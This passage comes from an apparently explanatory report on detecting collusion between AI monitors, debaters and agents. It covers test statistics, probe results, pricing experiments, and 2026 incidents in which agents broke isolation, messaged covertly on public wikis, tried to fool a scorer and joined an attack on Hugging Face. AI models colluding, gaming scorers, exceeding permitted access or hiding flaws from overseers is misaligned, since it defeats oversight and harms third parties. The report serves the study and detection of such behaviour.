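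### Telling a deal from a shared error

Planted flaws help to separate the two, because the testers can give the same ones to the monitor under different conditions.

Suppose a monitor working alone reports 80 of 100 planted flaws. It reports 78 when an actor can offer it deals but none can benefit both of them, and 55 when a deal can benefit both. Of the 45 flaws it misses in the last case, about 20 are ordinary errors, and the mutually beneficial deal probably accounts for most of the other 25. The testers should check that the monitor reported these 25 when it worked alone. They should also run it alone several times, because a model may find different flaws on each attempt.

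Other changes to the test affect deals and errors differently.

| Change | If the misses come from a deal | If they come from a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the bonus above anything the actor can pay | Misses fall | Little change |
| Use an actor that can't repay a favour | Misses fall | Little change |
| Plant flaws typical of a different model | Little change | Misses probably fall |

Blocking messages between the models is a weaker check, because copies that reason alike may keep a tacit deal without exchanging any.

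Suppose two monitors review the same work and each misses 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same flaw 4% of the time. A rate of 12% would look suspicious, but similar training alone could produce it. For comparison, testers need to know how often both miss the same flaw when neither can affect the other's reward.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a model accepts each offer with probability p, it refuses all n independent offers with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the acceptance rate when the model refuses every offer. The bound is about 3/n, so 300 refusals without an acceptance give a bound of about 1%, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. One acceptance in 300 offers raises the bound to about 1.6%.

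Even a low rate of deals may be too high in deployment. At a rate of 1%, a pair of AIs with 10,000 opportunities a day to make a deal would make 100 deals a day.

Comparing two conditions often takes more trials than showing that deals are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed flaws from 10% to 20%, testers need about 200 flaws in each condition. For a rise from 10% to 12%, they need about 3,800. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect about one false positive, so before testing starts they should write down where they expect deals to stop.

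These figures assume independent trials, but 300 repeats of one prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. If a model always accepts or always refuses under a given wording, 300 offers spread over six wordings amount to six observations. Six refusals are consistent with an acceptance rate of up to 39%. In a training test, each training run counts as one independent observation, however many offers the models handle during it.

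An overseer that checks the results after every trial will eventually see a suspicious streak by chance. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard solution. The overseer starts a score at 1 and, after each trial, multiplies it by the probability of the result under collusion divided by its probability under honest play. If the overseer raises an alarm only when the score reaches 100, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%.

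For example, suppose an honest monitor misses 20% of planted flaws and a colluding one misses 45%. Each miss multiplies the score by 0.45/0.20 = 2.25, and each report multiplies it by 0.55/0.80, or about 0.69. Six misses in a row would trigger the alarm. Catching a colluding monitor would take roughly 30 planted flaws on average. The guarantee depends on knowing how often an honest monitor misses flaws.

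### Offers of secret tools

The most direct experiment on whether language models accept deals used two four-player games. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered models either a secret message channel or a secret strategy hint. A model that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Small models received each offer 500 times and larger ones 100 times.

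Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Many of the alliances they proposed never formed because the chosen partner refused. For instance, GPT-4.1 always accepted the hint, but 97% of the time it invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which turned down every invitation.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every standard offer. By the formula above, 100 refusals put a model's acceptance rate below about 3%, but this bound applies only to the wording tested. When the offer described the same tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time.

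Other wordings lowered acceptance. When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to between 0% and 16%, but three of the four small models still accepted more than half the time. Removing the instruction to maximise points cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint from 100% to 14% but left its acceptance of the channel at 100%.

Zeng and Rudzicz also offered fair tools that every player could have. The ten models that had accepted the unfair tools accepted the fair ones at least 95% of the time, so some of their apparent willingness to collude may be a habit of accepting any tool offered. Qwen2.5-72B accepted every fair tool, which suggests it objected to the unfairness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the fair tools as well.

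Four small models then played games with the tools. In one game, players put cards face down and say what they are. They may lie, and only the next player can challenge the claim. After gaining the secret channel, allied players challenged 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their scores roughly tripled. About 74% of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other.

That promise closely resembles two debaters agreeing to let each other's false claims pass. But the allies profited at the expense of two other players, and a two-player debate has no other players. The experiment also didn't vary how much a tool was worth, so it can't test the joint-gain calculation's prediction that models accept profitable deals and refuse unprofitable ones.

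### Collusive prices and honest reasoning

Models can also coordinate without exchanging messages. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine models set prices for 300 rounds in markets with two or three firms. Each firm saw its rivals' previous prices and wrote out its reasoning before setting its own price. With two firms, the competitive price was about 1.47, and the price that maximised their combined profit was about 1.92.

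A collusion score of 0 means competitive profits, and 1 means the profits of a perfect cartel. Lee and Park also measured how closely the causes and effects a model described in its reasoning matched the statistical links in its behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | Collusion, two firms | Collusion, three firms | Faithfulness of reasoning, two firms |
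|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

GPT-5 had the most faithful reasoning and still earned profits above the competitive level. Across all the models, faithfulness and collusion had no statistically reliable relationship, so an overseer can't treat faithful reasoning as a sign that a model isn't colluding. Reading the reasoning can still help, because the two Claude models' reasoning included plans to cooperate, and their prices matched those plans.

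High profits alone don't prove that the models had a tacit deal. Llama-3.1 8B earned far less than competitive profits, so some models misjudge the best price, and a price that is too high could be a similar mistake. Running each model against a rival with a fixed price would help distinguish a deal from a mistake, because no deal is possible with such a rival. The results also varied a lot between runs. With three firms, each model had only six runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score of 0.41 under one of the two prompts had a standard deviation of 0.69.

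Capable models can reach a profitable pattern by watching each other's moves, which is relevant to debate and monitoring. But firms in a market can all profit from higher prices, so the finding may not hold when one model's gain is the other's loss.

### Detecting collusion from inside the models

An overseer with access to the models' internals can also check them for signs of collusion. Rose and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise collusion in simulated committee discussions. They then combined the probes' scores across all the agents in a group. The best way to combine the scores depends on how many agents collude and how strong the signal is.

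They then tried the probes on a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and secretly signalled to a teammate. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random colluding run above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. For each of four open-weight models, the best method reached 0.99 or 1.00. An AI judge that read only the conversation did badly. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it flagged every game, according to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*

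The agents in those experiments colluded because the researchers had told them to. The probes worked only partly in environments where agents colluded without being told to. In one of these environments, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so someone reading the conversations would have missed nearly all of the collusion.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested whether collusion probes detect the decision to collude or only the instruction to do so. Their committee and code-review episodes include agents that refused the instruction. The published type of probe couldn't tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A new probe trained with refusers as honest examples reached an AUROC of 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the model's input.

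The models' internal activity contains some trace of the decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts and let them choose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices reached an AUROC of 0.73 with the instruction removed, and it caught 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Probes also identified agents whose collusive goal came from extra training instead of a prompt, with an AUROC of 0.995. However, the researchers chose that goal, and a goal that emerges from ordinary rewards might look different.

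A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for imposing penalties if deals are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs involve a deal. A probe with this false-alarm rate that catches 45% of deals raises 45 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are correct. Such a probe is more useful for choosing which runs to audit.

Mohsin and Rahman also warn against scoring a run after its outcome is known. A rule that only checked how the agents voted reached 0.99 after the vote and detected nothing before it. The number of honest runs also matters, because a detector that raises no false alarms in 30 of them could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

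### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a large scale without being told to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

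Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they shared an interest in finding a way to fool the test's scorer. The attack grew out of that effort. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The AI classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or return a favour. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

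Some agents risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others. This is hard to explain as a series of self-interested deals, because an agent whose run has ended can't collect a favour in return. METR also found few explicit trades and didn't notice agents leaving the shared work to others.

A second case became public in September. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarises *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a report by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. Agents working on what seems to have been a web research test spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. The news site tbreak, citing Reuters, reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits to one German programming wiki and pooled their answers.

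An agent gives up very little by sharing an answer, so the wiki case is weaker evidence of self-sacrifice. It is also unclear how common such behaviour is. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more sites. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had stayed quiet about the wiki for weeks.

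### Why an agent might give up its own run

The simplest explanation is that the agents had little to lose. Many believed that their task was impossible or that the scorer would disqualify them. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run after reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent cancelled a risky experiment because it thought the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit. Both decisions fit a self-interested agent that helps others when doing so does little harm to its own task.

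Pressure from other agents may also have mattered. One agent promised to run a risky experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, and the first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, so they may have treated requests from their peers as instructions.

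The agents may also have placed some value on each other's success, and even a very small value could make a sacrifice worthwhile. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing its own test, and giving up that chance would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. On average, the agent loses 0.02 of a pass and the others gain 3 passes in total. The sacrifice is worthwhile for any agent that values another's pass at more than 0.7% of its own.

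Nearly all the agents were instances of the same model, so some may have volunteered because they expected others with poor prospects to make the same choice, rather than because they cared about them.

An experiment could test these explanations separately.

| Explanation | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to lose | Give agents tasks they can solve | Fewer volunteer |
| Pressure | Allow one request, with no follow-up | Fewer volunteer |
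| Training to collaborate | Use a version without that training | Fewer volunteer |
| Concern for other agents | Increase the number that benefit | More volunteer |
| Reasoning from similarity | Say that the others are different models | Fewer volunteer |

The investigators couldn't run such an experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model involved. The investigation covered only agents that took part in the message exchange, so it doesn't show how many others noticed the messages and ignored them. METR relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and warns that this may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

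### Debaters and monitors that care about each other

Unlike in debate, one agent's success did not reduce another's in either incident, so the incidents are not evidence that a debater would lose on purpose to help its opponent. But they do give designers a reason to include concern for other models in the payoff table.

Let w be how much a model values one unit of another model's payoff relative to one unit of its own. In the effort example, a debater that coasts alongside its opponent gets 0.5 + 0.5w. If it breaks the deal, it gets 0.8 + 0.1w. Keeping the deal is at least as good once w reaches 0.75, or 0.95 with a prize of 5, even if the two debaters never meet again. These are the same thresholds as for repeated debates.

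A monitor that cares about the actor may hide a flaw without being paid. Suppose the actor's stake is D, the monitor's bonus for reporting is b, and the monitor gives the actor's payoff a weight of w relative to its own. The monitor then does better by staying silent when w × D is greater than b. With a stake of 10 and a bonus of 6, this happens when w is above 0.6. A bonus equal to the stake prevents it unless the monitor cares more about the actor than about itself.

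That protection fails if one report would harm many actors. Suppose 100 actors use the same forbidden shortcut, and each would lose 10 if a monitor reported it. A monitor with a bonus of 10 would stay silent if w were above 1%. An overseer could respond by penalizing only the program under review and fixing the shortcut elsewhere.

A designer can estimate w by varying the first test so that the actor makes no offer. The testers tell the monitor that its report would take 10 points from the actor, then raise the bonus for reporting from 0 to 10 in small steps. If the monitor does not report flaws it can detect until the bonus reaches 3, its w is about 0.3. To rule out other reasons for silence, such as the effort of writing a report, the testers should repeat the test with an actor that would lose no points. They should then tell the monitor that the report will affect 100 actors and see whether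 it takes a larger bonus to get a report.
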